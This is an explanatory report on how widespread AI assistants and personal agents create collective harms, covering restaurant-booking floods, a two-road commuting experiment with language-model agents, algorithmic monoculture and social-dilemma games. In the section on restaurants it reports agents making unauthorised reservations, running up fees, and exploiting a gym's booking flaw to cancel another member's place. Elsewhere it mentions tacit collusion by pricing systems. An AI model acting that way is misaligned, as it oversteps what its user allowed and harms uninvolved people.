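# Systemic risks of AI assistants used at the scale of a society: cooperation failures, misinformation and market concentration

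## Why the effects of AI assistants on a whole society differ from their effects on one user

An AI assistant is a system that takes requests in ordinary language and answers questions or carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. A personal agent is an AI assistant that acts in the world for its user, such as by booking a trip, buying a television or writing to a landlord. When very many people use these systems, they can affect everyone, including people who have never used one.

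Widespread use of AI assistants can harm a society in three ways. Assistants may compete with one another or fail to coordinate. They may pass on false claims, or weaken the sources that people and assistants both draw on. And the market may become so concentrated that people have to go through a few firms for everything they look for. Widespread use can also do good. Assistants that coordinate well could ease traffic jams, or help people with opposed views reach agreement.

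### How many people use assistants

In early December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February, and more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, cautions against comparing the subscriber figure with the 50 million OpenAI reported in February, because the older count left out business plans.

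Personal agents are much newer and reach far fewer people. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, or roughly one resident in forty. Muse can browse the web, send emails and book travel, but people mostly use it to shop, and the average purchase is above $200, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

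Fewer people use an agent regularly than set one up, though. Zuckerberg said that a quarter of adopters use Muse daily, which would be perhaps 2.5 million people. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, based on internal company data, that more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week a few weeks after the launch.

OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, keep working after the user has closed the app. A user can ask a Dot to watch an internet bill, and it will flag a price rise and look for a better deal. At first, a Dot on a personal account required the Pro plan, which starts at $100. OpenAI opened Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December, after a trial with some subscribers in November (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Since Dots come with paid plans,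 they have at most roughly as many users as the 100 million paying subscribers, and probably far fewer.

More than a billion people already get answers from AI assistants, but so far only some millions have assistants act for them, through products that are a few months old.

### A hundred households looking for a flat

One job listed in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is watching several websites for apartments that fit the user's budget and preferences. A hypothetical agent could also write to the landlords.

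Suppose 100 households in a town are each looking for a flat (all the numbers here are invented). Without AI agents, each household writes to a handful of landlords, the landlords read every letter, and the search is worth 10 points to each household. Then one household has its agent write to every landlord in town and gets more viewings, worth 2 extra points. The agent has done its job perfectly, but each landlord has one more letter to read, so replies to everyone else arrive a little later. Each of the other 99 households loses 0.06 points, too little for anyone to notice.

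Those 0.06 points are an externality, a loss or gain that one person's use of an assistant causes for others who had no say in it. Over 99 households they add up to 5.94 points, almost three times what the user gained.

Write *k* for the number of other households whose agents write to everybody. Then:

- a household that writes by hand gets 10 − 0.06*k*;
- a household whose agent writes to everybody gets 12 − 0.06*k*.

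The second line is always 2 points higher, so every household has a reason to use its agent this way, whatever the others do. If all 100 do this, *k* is 99 for each household and each ends up with 6.06 points, down from 10. That drop is a systemic effect, meaning a change in a collective outcome that appears only when many people use assistants and that nobody can see in any single use. In this example, the log of one agent would contain a polite, well-written enquiry about a flat.

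If one household switches its agent off while the other 99 keep theirs on, its score falls to 4.06, the same as that of a household that never had an agent. No household therefore has a reason to switch off alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The town is also in a social dilemma, because each household gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off when everyone does.

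The harm in this example depends entirely on the made-up figure of 0.06. If one household's mass mailing took less than about 0.02 points from each of the others, the town would be better off with everybody using agents, although a household without one would still lose. The externality could even be positive if agents checked a landlord's conditions before writing, because this would spare everyone many hopeless letters. Whether assistants help or harm a group therefore depends on the size of these effects, which user satisfaction does not measure.

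### The first account of the whole problem

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, April 2024) sets out this question as a whole. It has 57 authors, most of them at Google DeepMind or Google Research. In a short summary for DeepMind's website, also titled *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) call the paper "the first systematic treatment" of the ethical and societal questions that advanced assistants raise. The paper defines assistants to include only systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions, so it is mostly about what people now call personal agents.

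Engineers call an AI system "aligned" when it behaves as people want. Gabriel and colleagues argue that alignment involves four parties, namely the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant can do exactly what its user wants and still be misaligned with society. Fitting an assistant to one user resembles an optimisation problem, in which the aim is to maximise the user's goals within the limits of laws and norms. When there are many assistants, the best action for each changes with what the others do, so what matters is where the whole system settles.

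Five chapters of the paper deal with risks to society:

- *Cooperation.* Assistants that are loyal to their users may land everyone in social dilemmas, put pressure on other people by committing their users to a fixed position, or set off runaway feedback loops.
- *Access.* People with assistants may pull away from people without them.
- *Misinformation.* Users may trust assistants too readily, or get slanted answers that match their expectations. Masses of plausible but poor text may erode trust in shared knowledge, and propagandists gain a covert way to target individuals.
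- *The economy.* The authors look at employment, job quality, productivity growth and inequality.
- *The environment.* Assistants may raise the demand for computing, and with it energy use and carbon emissions.

The paper also notes that evaluators concentrate on the model itself and do much less to assess how people use it or how it affects society. It argues that small controlled experiments probably cannot fill this gap, and calls for continuous monitoring after release that includes people who do not use assistants. It also argues for acting quickly, because cooperation can break down after a small change in conditions and then need a much larger change in the opposite direction to recover.

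These were all predictions, made in the spring of 2024 when there was hardly a product to study, and the authors call their own method speculative. The four variables in the economics chapter do not include concentration among the firms that provide assistants, an omission that stands out in late 2026.

### What turns private use into a collective effect

Many assistants act on the same resource, such as a landlord's attention, a stretch of road or the tables of a restaurant on a Friday night. People have always competed for such things, but effort, manners and the fear of a bad reputation limited the competition. Writing to a hundred landlords, for example, used to take a weekend. Gabriel and colleagues worry that assistants will let a great many people pursue their own interest without those limits. They cite as a precedent software that buys tickets in bulk for resale.

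Speed is another danger. On 6 May 2010, US share indices began to fall at 2:32 pm, and by 2:47 pm shares had lost a trillion dollars of market value. Most of it had returned twenty minutes later. Many experts blame trading algorithms caught in a cycle of selling, which ended only when an automatic "circuit breaker" paused the market. Household agents buying televisions are very different from trading algorithms, but the same kind of loop can occur wherever many fast programs respond to one another.

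Shared resources can also be where assistants do the most good. The same authors suggest that networked assistants could route cars around congestion, or run energy-intensive household jobs when green electricity is plentiful, as long as users agree to share the necessary information.

Many users also depend on the same few models, a condition known as monoculture. Training a leading model is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, so millions of assistants can run on one model. Suppose that 1,000 people ask the same question, each consulting an adviser who is wrong 1% of the time. If the advisers err independently, about 10 people get a wrong answer, and almost never more than 30. If everyone instead consults one model that errs in the same way for all of them, all 1,000 get a wrong answer to about one question in 100 and a right answer to the rest. The average is 10 wrong answers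 per question in both cases, but when the shared model is wrong, nobody else has the right answer and can point out the mistake. Real assistants fall between these two cases, since one model can give different people different answers.

Monoculture has advantages, such as letting a developer correct an error for everyone at once. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) also note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that systems built on the same underlying model may predict one another more easily, which could help them cooperate.

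A firm that businesses must go through to reach their customers is a gatekeeper. If it changes how its agents rank sellers, it can redirect millions of purchases, while each user sees only one reasonable suggestion. Meta is not yet a gatekeeper of this kind, but it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and it is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for how consumers' agents deal with businesses' agents. Osmonbekov points out that this could bring retailers customers but also gives Meta more influence over which sellers people discover. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects adoption to be uneven among businesses that are wary of giving up their customer relationships.

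A provider in that position could also limit every agent in the town with the flats to ten letters, which no single household can do. But its customers would then lose out to those of any rival without such a limit. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that such rules have to come from a regulator or an agreement among providers, with penalties for breaking them. Even that works only where someone can write the rule down. A ban on shoplifting is easy to build into an assistant, but it is harder to code a rule for whether its user ought to pay for a fireworks show they can see clearly from the street.

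### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Assistants that deal directly with one another can fail in different ways. Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classify these failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether we want them to cooperate at all.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to choose compatible actions. The standard example is traffic, which works if everyone drives on the same side of the road, whether left or right, but not if drivers use a mixture of the two. Miscoordination is most likely when a single person or firm uses several agents for one job. For example, one agent might book the flights while another books the hotel for the wrong night.

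Conflict, in their usage, is any case in which agents with partly different goals, hostile or not, end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. The flat hunt is a conflict in this sense, and so are social dilemmas generally.

Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the arrangement. The classic example is sellers who work together to keep prices high. It can be tacit, meaning that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. It can also occur without the developers of a pricing system intending it, because a system that learns from its results may learn to set high prices if they are more profitable.

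The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure may worsen another. Miscoordination should shrink as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they stem from incentives, and a more capable agent acts on its user's incentives more effectively. But capable agents might also find compromises that people had overlooked, or monitor whether the parties keep to an agreement. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge such benefits but say they leave them almost entirely aside.

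They also leave out any risk that a single AI system could pose in much the same way, so their scheme barely covers an assistant that misinforms its user or a provider that favours certain sellers. Even among interacting agents, the categories can be hard to separate. For example, if a hundred agents all pick the same quiet hour at the town hall, that is close to miscoordination if any other hour would have suited their users just as well, but it is conflict if all the users needed that hour.

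## What happens when many assistants want the same scarce thing

Gabriel and colleagues warned in an April 2024 post for DeepMind's website that thousands of assistants might try to book the same service at once and crash it. They wrote that the assistants would ideally coordinate with one another and with the service to find something that suited more people. In autumn 2026, restaurants in the United States and Britain began to complain about booking agents. Their complaints were less about crashes than about tables gone in seconds, phone calls from machines and bookings that fell through.

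When many assistants seek the same scarce thing, their requests can overwhelm whoever has to answer them. Assistants that run on similar models can also all make the same move, which does harm even if each of them sends only one request.

### When asking becomes nearly free

In an invented example, a restaurant has 20 tables on a Friday night. Dinner there is worth £10 more to a party than dinner anywhere else, and each attempt to get a table, such as a phone call, takes time worth 50p. If there are *R* attempts and all have the same chance, each is worth £10 × 20/*R* on average. People keep trying while that is more than 50p, so the number of attempts settles at 400.

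If agents cut the cost of an attempt to half a penny, the number of attempts rises to 40,000 by the same arithmetic. In general, it settles at *vT*/*c*, where *T* is the number of tables, *v* is how much more a table is worth to a party than its next best option, and *c* is the cost of one attempt. Dividing *c* by 100 multiplies the number of attempts by 100, but the number of tables stays the same.

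The diners as a group save nothing, because 400 attempts at 50p and 40,000 attempts at half a penny both come to £200. The restaurant still seats 20 parties, but if each attempt takes up 10p of staff time, the cost of handling them rises from £40 to £4,000. Diners without an agent also lose. A phone call still costs them 50p but is now worth half a penny, so most would stop calling.

Real floods of requests should be milder than this calculation implies, because one more visit puts almost no load on a booking website and a party stops looking once it has a table. Agents that watch for cancellations can also fill tables that would have stayed empty. The calculation is most accurate where a person has to read or answer every request.

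Job applications are the clearest example. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that people were submitting about 11,000 applications a minute on LinkedIn, over 45% more than a year earlier. AI tools can't account for the whole increase, because people also apply for more jobs when jobs are hard to find.

Easy requests also do a second kind of damage, because receivers can no longer learn anything from the effort a request took. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, studied this on the freelancing site Freelancer.com. Before language models, employers there were willing to pay noticeably more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job. Afterwards they were not, presumably because anyone could now produce a tailored letter. In a simulated market where written applications carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less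 often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Good applicants were therefore among those harmed, even if they had written their applications themselves.

Even a single agent can waste people's time. The programmer Willison (2026) commented on an experiment in which an agent ordered goods from real suppliers. When it made a mistake, it often sent them several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. Willison objected that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to take part, and wanted a human to approve any action that affects others.

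### What restaurants have reported

In the best-documented restaurant case, the booking platform Resy banned an entrepreneur in August 2026 whose agent had been searching for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib in New York's West Village. *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026) cites a September CNN report that the agent checked "hundreds of times every hour of the day". A Taiwanese article, *AI開始替消費者搶餐廳訂位 餐飲業者得先整理自己的訂位流程* (曾, 2026), puts the peak at about 200 requests an hour and describes the suspension as temporary.

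At that rate the agent would make 4,800 requests a day. Even a diner who checked every ten minutes from eight in the morning until midnight would make only 96.

*AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Resy has since banned bots, and that people at the company say it has had to close several accounts that used them to book tables at 4 Charles. By contrast, OpenTable, a rival platform, opened a booking channel inside ChatGPT on 10 August. In September, its first full month, restaurants seated 190,000 diners who had booked that way, the finance chief of OpenTable's parent company, Booking Holdings, told investors (EconoTimes, *OpenTable's ChatGPT Integration Accounted for 190,000 Seated Covers in September*, 2026). That is more than 6,000 diners a day. The company's chief executive called it one of OpenTable's fastest-growing channels, though from a small base.

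Most of the remaining evidence is anecdotal. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, tried to book at Julius' Castle in San Francisco at noon, when it released a month of tables. They were gone in about 90 seconds, and Barmann finds it hard to believe that only humans were clicking. That may be right, but a newly reopened landmark with a release time everyone knows could probably sell out to humans fairly quickly too. Only the platform's logs could settle the question.

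The same article quotes Amanda Signorelli, a co-owner of New York's Golden Steer, who told Grub Street that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, such as a table for five when the party is two. If she is right, agents do more harm than just shifting tables from one diner to another, because when a booked table goes unused, the restaurant and the diner who wanted it both lose. OpenTable could check her claim by comparing cancellation rates for ChatGPT and its other channels, but so far it has given only the number of people seated.

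The British reports offer even less evidence. Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, and the Guardian ran its story about restaurants and booking bots four days later. Dave Strauss, who co-owns the London restaurant Bouchon Racine and answers its phone himself, took a call from a very realistic voice that seemed slightly off. He asked whether it was a bot, and it replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." Strauss told it never to call again. *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* (Kowalski, 2026) notes that nobody has confirmed the caller was Muse.

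Kimberley Coke, a concierge whom celebrities pay to get them tables, called the bots terrifying. She is also in direct competition with them.

Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) notes that nobody has published comprehensive figures on the disruption in Britain, and that the problem isn't limited to one product, since some of the traffic comes from software that breaks the platforms' terms of use. Bots were grabbing tables long before personal agents existed, and in 2024 New York passed rules against services that use them. Reselling tables used to take some technical skill, but now anyone with a subscription can ask an agent to watch for openings.

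The evidence shows only that some people's agents make far more requests than a person could, that a few famous restaurants have suffered for it, and that platforms have found the problem serious enough to ban accounts. It is unknown whether ordinary diners now find it harder to get a table at ordinary restaurants. There is some reason to doubt it, because a restaurant with free tables on a Tuesday gains from every additional way for diners to find it.

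Agents have also harmed their own users. The assistant Instinct ran up a $200 no-show fee for one user, made reservations that users had not authorised, and got some users banned from platforms (Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026)). In another case, an agent found a flaw in a gym's reservation system and moved its user up the waiting list by cancelling the booking of a member who had no dealings with the agent, according to News Radio KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026).

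### Fifty agents and two roads

In the restaurant example, the number of requests causes the harm. In an experiment at the University of Tokyo, the outcome was very bad even though every agent made exactly one choice a day.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents commute along one of two identical roads. If *n* of *N* commuters take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. This is a congestion game, in which an option gets worse as more players choose it. With 25 agents on each road, every trip takes 60 minutes. This split gives the lowest possible average and is also a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone would have a longer trip. Self-interest therefore doesn't conflict with the common good here, as it did for the hundred households looking for a flat.

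Each agent was a separate call to the same small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. It received the rules, its own road and travel time on the last five days, and in most conditions a daily traffic message. All agents also had an instruction to consider how others might react to the same information. Ezaki and colleagues compared four versions, each in ten runs of 60 days:

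- With no message, the median travel time was 96 minutes. Nearly every agent changed roads every morning, so the traffic jam simply moved back and forth.
- With yesterday's travel times for both roads, it was 71 minutes.
- With a tip naming the road that had been less crowded, it was 64 minutes.
- With the same tip and one added sentence, which warned that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, it was 95 minutes.

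In the last version, about 96% of the agents used one road day after day while the other was nearly empty. Suppose 47 are on the crowded road and 3 on the other. Each of the 47 needs 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If one of them switches, the quiet road has 4 drivers, and each needs 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. Almost any agent could have saved about 69 minutes by switching alone, so this was not an equilibrium, yet only about 7% switched on a typical day. The pattern continued unchanged when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days, so it was not just an early adjustment problem.

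The agents probably all concluded from the warning that everyone else was about to move to the quiet road, so they stayed put. The predicted rush therefore never came, and the same warning went out again the next morning. In one run that the researchers coded, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. A model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to how it reached a decision, but the agents' behaviour also fits this explanation. The few that tried the quiet road and had a fast trip nearly always went back to the jam the next day.

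Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 where the others saw yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five agents warned and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70% of the agents that saw the travel times took the quieter road, which was too many, compared with about 4% of warned agents. If a share *x* gets the warning, the roads balance when 0.7(1 − *x*) + 0.04*x* = 0.5, so *x* is roughly 0.3. The agents did better when they had different information, although none of them had become better at the game.

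#### Other models

The effect depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more often after the warning, but neither locked onto one road, and the warning added only about 3 minutes for Haiku and 5 for Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, its average with the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes, and it also stopped locking onto one road.

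Better reasoning does not necessarily solve the problem. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, locked onto one road in all ten runs, and the tip alone was enough to cause this. Its trips averaged about 90 minutes with or without the warning. Luna may already have been considering other drivers without the warning, since its reasons mentioned them in 88% of decisions, compared with 61% for the older model given the same tip.

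#### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. Their groups averaged about 62 minutes whether they saw travel times or the tip with the warning, almost exactly what 20 people would average by flipping coins. Most said the messages had influenced them, but some consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, so their choices roughly cancelled out. Of 100 GPT agents in groups of the same size, 98 avoided the recommended road more than nine times in ten.

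Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents. All of them received the tip and the warning. The table shows the average trip time in minutes.

| Agents among 20 drivers | People | Agents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

With ten agents, the overall average travel time looks fine, but people got to work about nine minutes faster than the agents because they noticed that one road was always quieter and switched to it. With fifteen agents, the gap grew to more than half an hour. Of the 240 people in mixed groups, 129 beat the 60 minutes that the trip would take if traffic split evenly between the roads, but no agent did.

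An agent that books the last table at a restaurant hurts people who don't have an agent. On these roads, people without agents benefited. The agents had no users, but any users would have been worse off. Agents can therefore help or harm non-users, and a group average can completely hide the effect.

These results call for some caution. Real commuters have routes of different lengths, and navigation software does not normally ask a language model to guess what everyone else will do. The instruction to think about others' reactions may have encouraged the behaviour that caused the jam. The mixed groups were also not all recruited in a random order. Still, the underlying situation is fairly common. For example, an agent that has information that the town hall is quiet on Tuesday mornings can infer that other agents probably have it too.

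### Whether a mixture of models would help

Ezaki and colleagues blame the jam on many similar decision-makers reacting to the same message, which makes it a case of monoculture. Economists and computer scientists had studied monoculture for several years, mostly with employers rather than drivers in mind.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a better tool can produce a worse result when everybody uses it. In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same pool of candidates. Each can use its own recruiters or a shared algorithm that is slightly more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from the same ranking, including any mistakes in it. Its own recruiters would assess the candidates independently and might spot someone the first firm had missed. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this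 can create a social dilemma, in which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires together would be better if neither used it.

The main question for applicants is whether the same people are rejected everywhere. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good candidates. If their errors are independent, all three reject one good candidate in a thousand. If they share one model that always gives the same verdict, all three reject one in ten. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) proposed measuring monoculture by dividing the observed rate of universal failure by the rate expected from independent errors, which gives 100 in this example. In its experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same individuals more often than expected by chance. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects,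 depending on how developers adapted it.

Later tests suggest that buying from different companies only partly protects against shared errors. Connor Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems for tasks such as recognising speech and images in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), and found that every system failed on some of the same inputs. Improvements to single systems rarely helped in those cases. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared several hundred language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

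Personal agents could even create scarcity this way, though nobody has yet shown it happening. If most agents in a city favoured the same Italian restaurant, it would be full for weeks while the one next door had free tables.

#### Johnson's contrary result

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) seems to reverse the argument. Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, had seven agents compete for a resource with room for between one and six of them, like seven electric cars sharing a few charging points. Each agent used a very small language model (124 to 410 million parameters) to predict the next round's demand from recent numbers. A separate setting determined how far the agent followed or went against that prediction. The resource overloaded whenever more agents tried to use it than it had room for.

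When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, populations of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than the simplest population did. When there was more room, they brought overload close to zero and did best. Johnson therefore argues that capacity divided by population determines whether sophistication helps, and that this ratio can be calculated before deployment. A city with seven cars and two charging stations should run "identical cheap firmware", but with five stations it should invest in diverse models that learn.

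The explanation is group size. Agents with similar settings tend to move together, and they often form two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Three cars arriving together will overload two charging points but not four.

However, the "identical" agents that did so well were a mathematical baseline, not language models. Each agent flips its own coin and tries with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, a ratio that Johnson's other agents are not given. The coins are identical but land independently, so in the sense that matters here these agents are the opposite of a monoculture. With two places for seven agents, they would still overload the resource in about 32% of rounds. Johnson's worst performer under scarcity, also calculated rather than run, was a population of identical models that learn, because all seven can end up acting together. Diverse models did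 better.

The experiment's results mostly match those from Tokyo. Harm arises when the assistants' decisions are correlated. Using different models is one way to avoid this, but their decisions can also become correlated, and flipping a coin is more reliable.

Johnson also finds that some individuals "profit handsomely" while the system fails. When seven agents competed for a single place, the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, and one type of agent still won 84% of the time. But an agent in this game also wins by staying away from an overloaded resource. Since at most 8.5% of rounds were free of overload, these agents must have won that way in at least three quarters of all rounds, and they were rarely served.

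The models were tiny, and one of them, GPT-2, dates from 2019. Johnson defends the choice by arguing that small devices without a reliable connection would run small models. Johnson also cites another test in which much larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) played the same game and did worse. The exact threshold of one half probably shouldn't be applied to restaurants. But the general point about scarcity fits restaurateurs' complaints, which centre on places like 4 Charles, where the people who want a table outnumber the tables many times over.

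### Who pays for each remedy

The formula for the restaurant, *vT*/*c*, shows where to intervene. The restaurant can add tables, which is slow and expensive. Otherwise it has to make requests costly again, cap them, or stop rewarding people for sending more.

**Blocking and rate limits.** Resy's suspension of the man with the busy agent is the simplest kind of cap. Airlines and banks have gone further. *United blocks AI assistants from booking flights* (Jairaj, 2026) reported United's block in November. According to *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work* (Owen, 2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, Delta had already stopped agents from booking tickets, JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab kept them out of customers' accounts for security reasons, and Yelp admitted only agents whose makers paid for its data. The burden of a block falls on users with harmless errands,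 and sometimes on people whom an anti-bot tool mistakes for a machine.

A limit on each user does not limit the total. Kowalski, citing Meta's help page, reports that Muse can make up to 20 phone calls a day. If that allowance applies to each user, a thousand users could place 20,000 calls a day, and a popular restaurant would get many of them.

One response is to go back to the telephone. Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand and two other London restaurants, says diners will find it much easier to get a prime table by phoning. Strauss would drop online booking if he could. A phone call takes a person's time, so *c* goes up again. But it also takes the restaurant's time, and it shuts out diners who can't call during opening hours or can't use a phone. It works only as long as machines don't call, and Strauss has already received a call from one.

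**Official channels.** Resy has banned bots, but it has also announced that diners can book Resy restaurants inside ChatGPT, and it lets Claude show available tables and help users get one. In an official channel, the platform sees who is asking and decides what the assistant can do, and agents don't have to keep reloading its pages. Diners lose little under this arrangement. Restaurants outside the connected platforms may lose more, because an assistant may not show their tables at all.

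A deposit that the restaurant returns when the party arrives costs a reliable diner almost nothing, but makes it expensive to hold five tables and use one. It therefore targets the empty-table problem that Signorelli describes. It does not stop an agent from checking a page 200 times an hour, because checking remains free. The burden falls on people who have to cancel for good reasons, people with little money to spare, and users whose agents book something they did not want. Restaurants also have to collect the money, and Barmann writes that when they charge cancellation fees, some customers reply with multi-page emails, written as if by a lawyer, that question whether the fee is legal.

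The restaurant could hold a lottery, taking requests for a whole day, allowing one per party, and drawing the winners at random. An agent would gain nothing by asking first or asking repeatedly, so requests would fall to one for each party that wants a table. People without agents would have the same chance as everyone else. But a lottery ignores how much people want the table, so a couple celebrating an anniversary may lose out to someone who is only mildly curious. Everyone also has to wait for the draw. The restaurant must also be able to verify that each entry comes from a different person, or agents will enter under many names.

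**Auctions.** If the restaurant sells its tables to the highest bidders, it collects much of the value that diners would otherwise waste on trying to book, up to £200 a night in the invented example. Sending extra requests doesn't help a diner unless they also bid more. The tables go to the people who will pay most, not necessarily those who want them most, and people with less money go without. A restaurant that relies on regulars might not like the result even if it earns more.

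British regulators have so far focused on the people who use agents. The Competition and Markets Authority persuaded Meta to make Muse's terms fairer before the launch, and says existing consumer law applies to personal agents. The Information Commissioner's Office has also raised the issue of personal data belonging to people who do not use Muse. Business Quarter mentions no rule that would make anyone pay restaurants for the time they spend dealing with the calls.

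None of these measures would have cleared the road in Tokyo. Each agent there made only one choice a day, so there was nothing to cap. A toll on the crowded road might not have worked either, because the agents had already passed up a chance to save 69 minutes. It would be easier to vary what the agents hear, or to have each one pick its road at random. If each of the fifty agents flipped a coin, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes, which is shorter than under any of the four messages, and no driver would have a reason to object.

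## When serving each user well leaves the group worse off

Each of the hundred households looking for a flat gains when its agent writes to every landlord, so flipping coins would not help them. Economists study social dilemmas like this one with a few simple games, and researchers now test language models on the same games.

### A pot that pays everyone back

In the public goods game, each of *n* players has a stake worth 1 point and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor *k*, and every player gets an equal share of it, including those who put nothing in. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, set *k* to 2, which gives each player

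payoff = 2 × (number of contributors) / *n*, plus 1 for a player who kept the stake.

Each contribution turns 1 point into 2, whatever the size of the group. In a group of 4, the contributor gets back 2/4, or 0.5 points, and the other three share the remaining 1.5. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back 2/64, or about 0.03. A player who contributes therefore loses half a point in the small group and almost the whole point in the large one.

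If everybody else contributes, a player in the small group gets 2 points for contributing and 2.5 for keeping the stake. In the large group, the player gets 2 points for contributing and 2.97 for keeping it. Keeping the stake gives a player more points however many others contribute, so the only Nash equilibrium is for all players to keep their stakes. They then get 1 point each, when they would have had 2 if everyone had contributed. Contributors get more than 1 point only if more than half the group contributes, which takes three players in the small group and 33 in the large one.

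Willis and colleagues have in mind cases like an online service that slows down when many people's assistants use it heavily. The assistants don't know one another and can't agree on a limit. They also act too fast for users to approve each request, so a user can only give a general instruction.

The same researchers used two other games. In the collective-risk game, a disaster strikes unless at least half the players contribute. If enough do, everybody gets 2 points, and those who gave nothing also keep their 1 point. The group does best if exactly half contribute, but each player would rather be in the half that doesn't. The worst outcome is falling one contributor short, because every contribution is then wasted.

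In the common-pool game, players share a resource such as a forest, which they can log lightly or heavily. Heavy logging brings in twice as much in that round. The forest grows back completely if everyone logs lightly, but a single round in which everyone logs heavily leaves nothing to grow back.

### When users copy whoever earns more

Willis and colleagues asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for these games in plain English and then turn them into short programs. Half the requests asked for a "collective" strategy or used a synonym such as "altruistic". The other half asked for a "selfish" strategy or used a similar word such as "opportunistic". This produced 9,216 programs. They take little compute to run in large groups, and a developer can read them before release.

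The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one of the models and one of the two instructions. In every generation, each user's program played four games of 20 rounds, with access only to the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round. Each user then looked at one other user, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction the more that user had earned. Copying only weakly favored higher earners, since users switched at least 27% of the time even when the other user had earned far less, but it continued for 2,000 generations.

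The table shows where the simulated populations settled. Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | "Collective" users, groups of 4 | "Collective" users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

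The large groups' 23% welfare in the collective-risk game is about what they would have had if no one had tried to prevent the disaster. A group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would have 24% welfare, because the bottom of the scale is the case where the group just misses the target.

Small groups did better partly because of which users happened to be grouped together. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, about one in sixteen groups of four consists only of such users. These groups earn a lot, and others copy them. A group of 64 would essentially never consist only of collective users by chance, so selfish users always have someone to take advantage of.

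Models also responded differently to the same instruction. When researchers grouped each model's programs together in the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs kept welfare fairly high because they tended to cooperate until the last round, while GPT's selfish programs reduced it almost to the minimum. Yet in groups of 64, GPT with the selfish instruction ended up with 65% of all users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. Users adopted this setup, though it was the worst for the group, because it gave them higher payoffs than the other setups in use.

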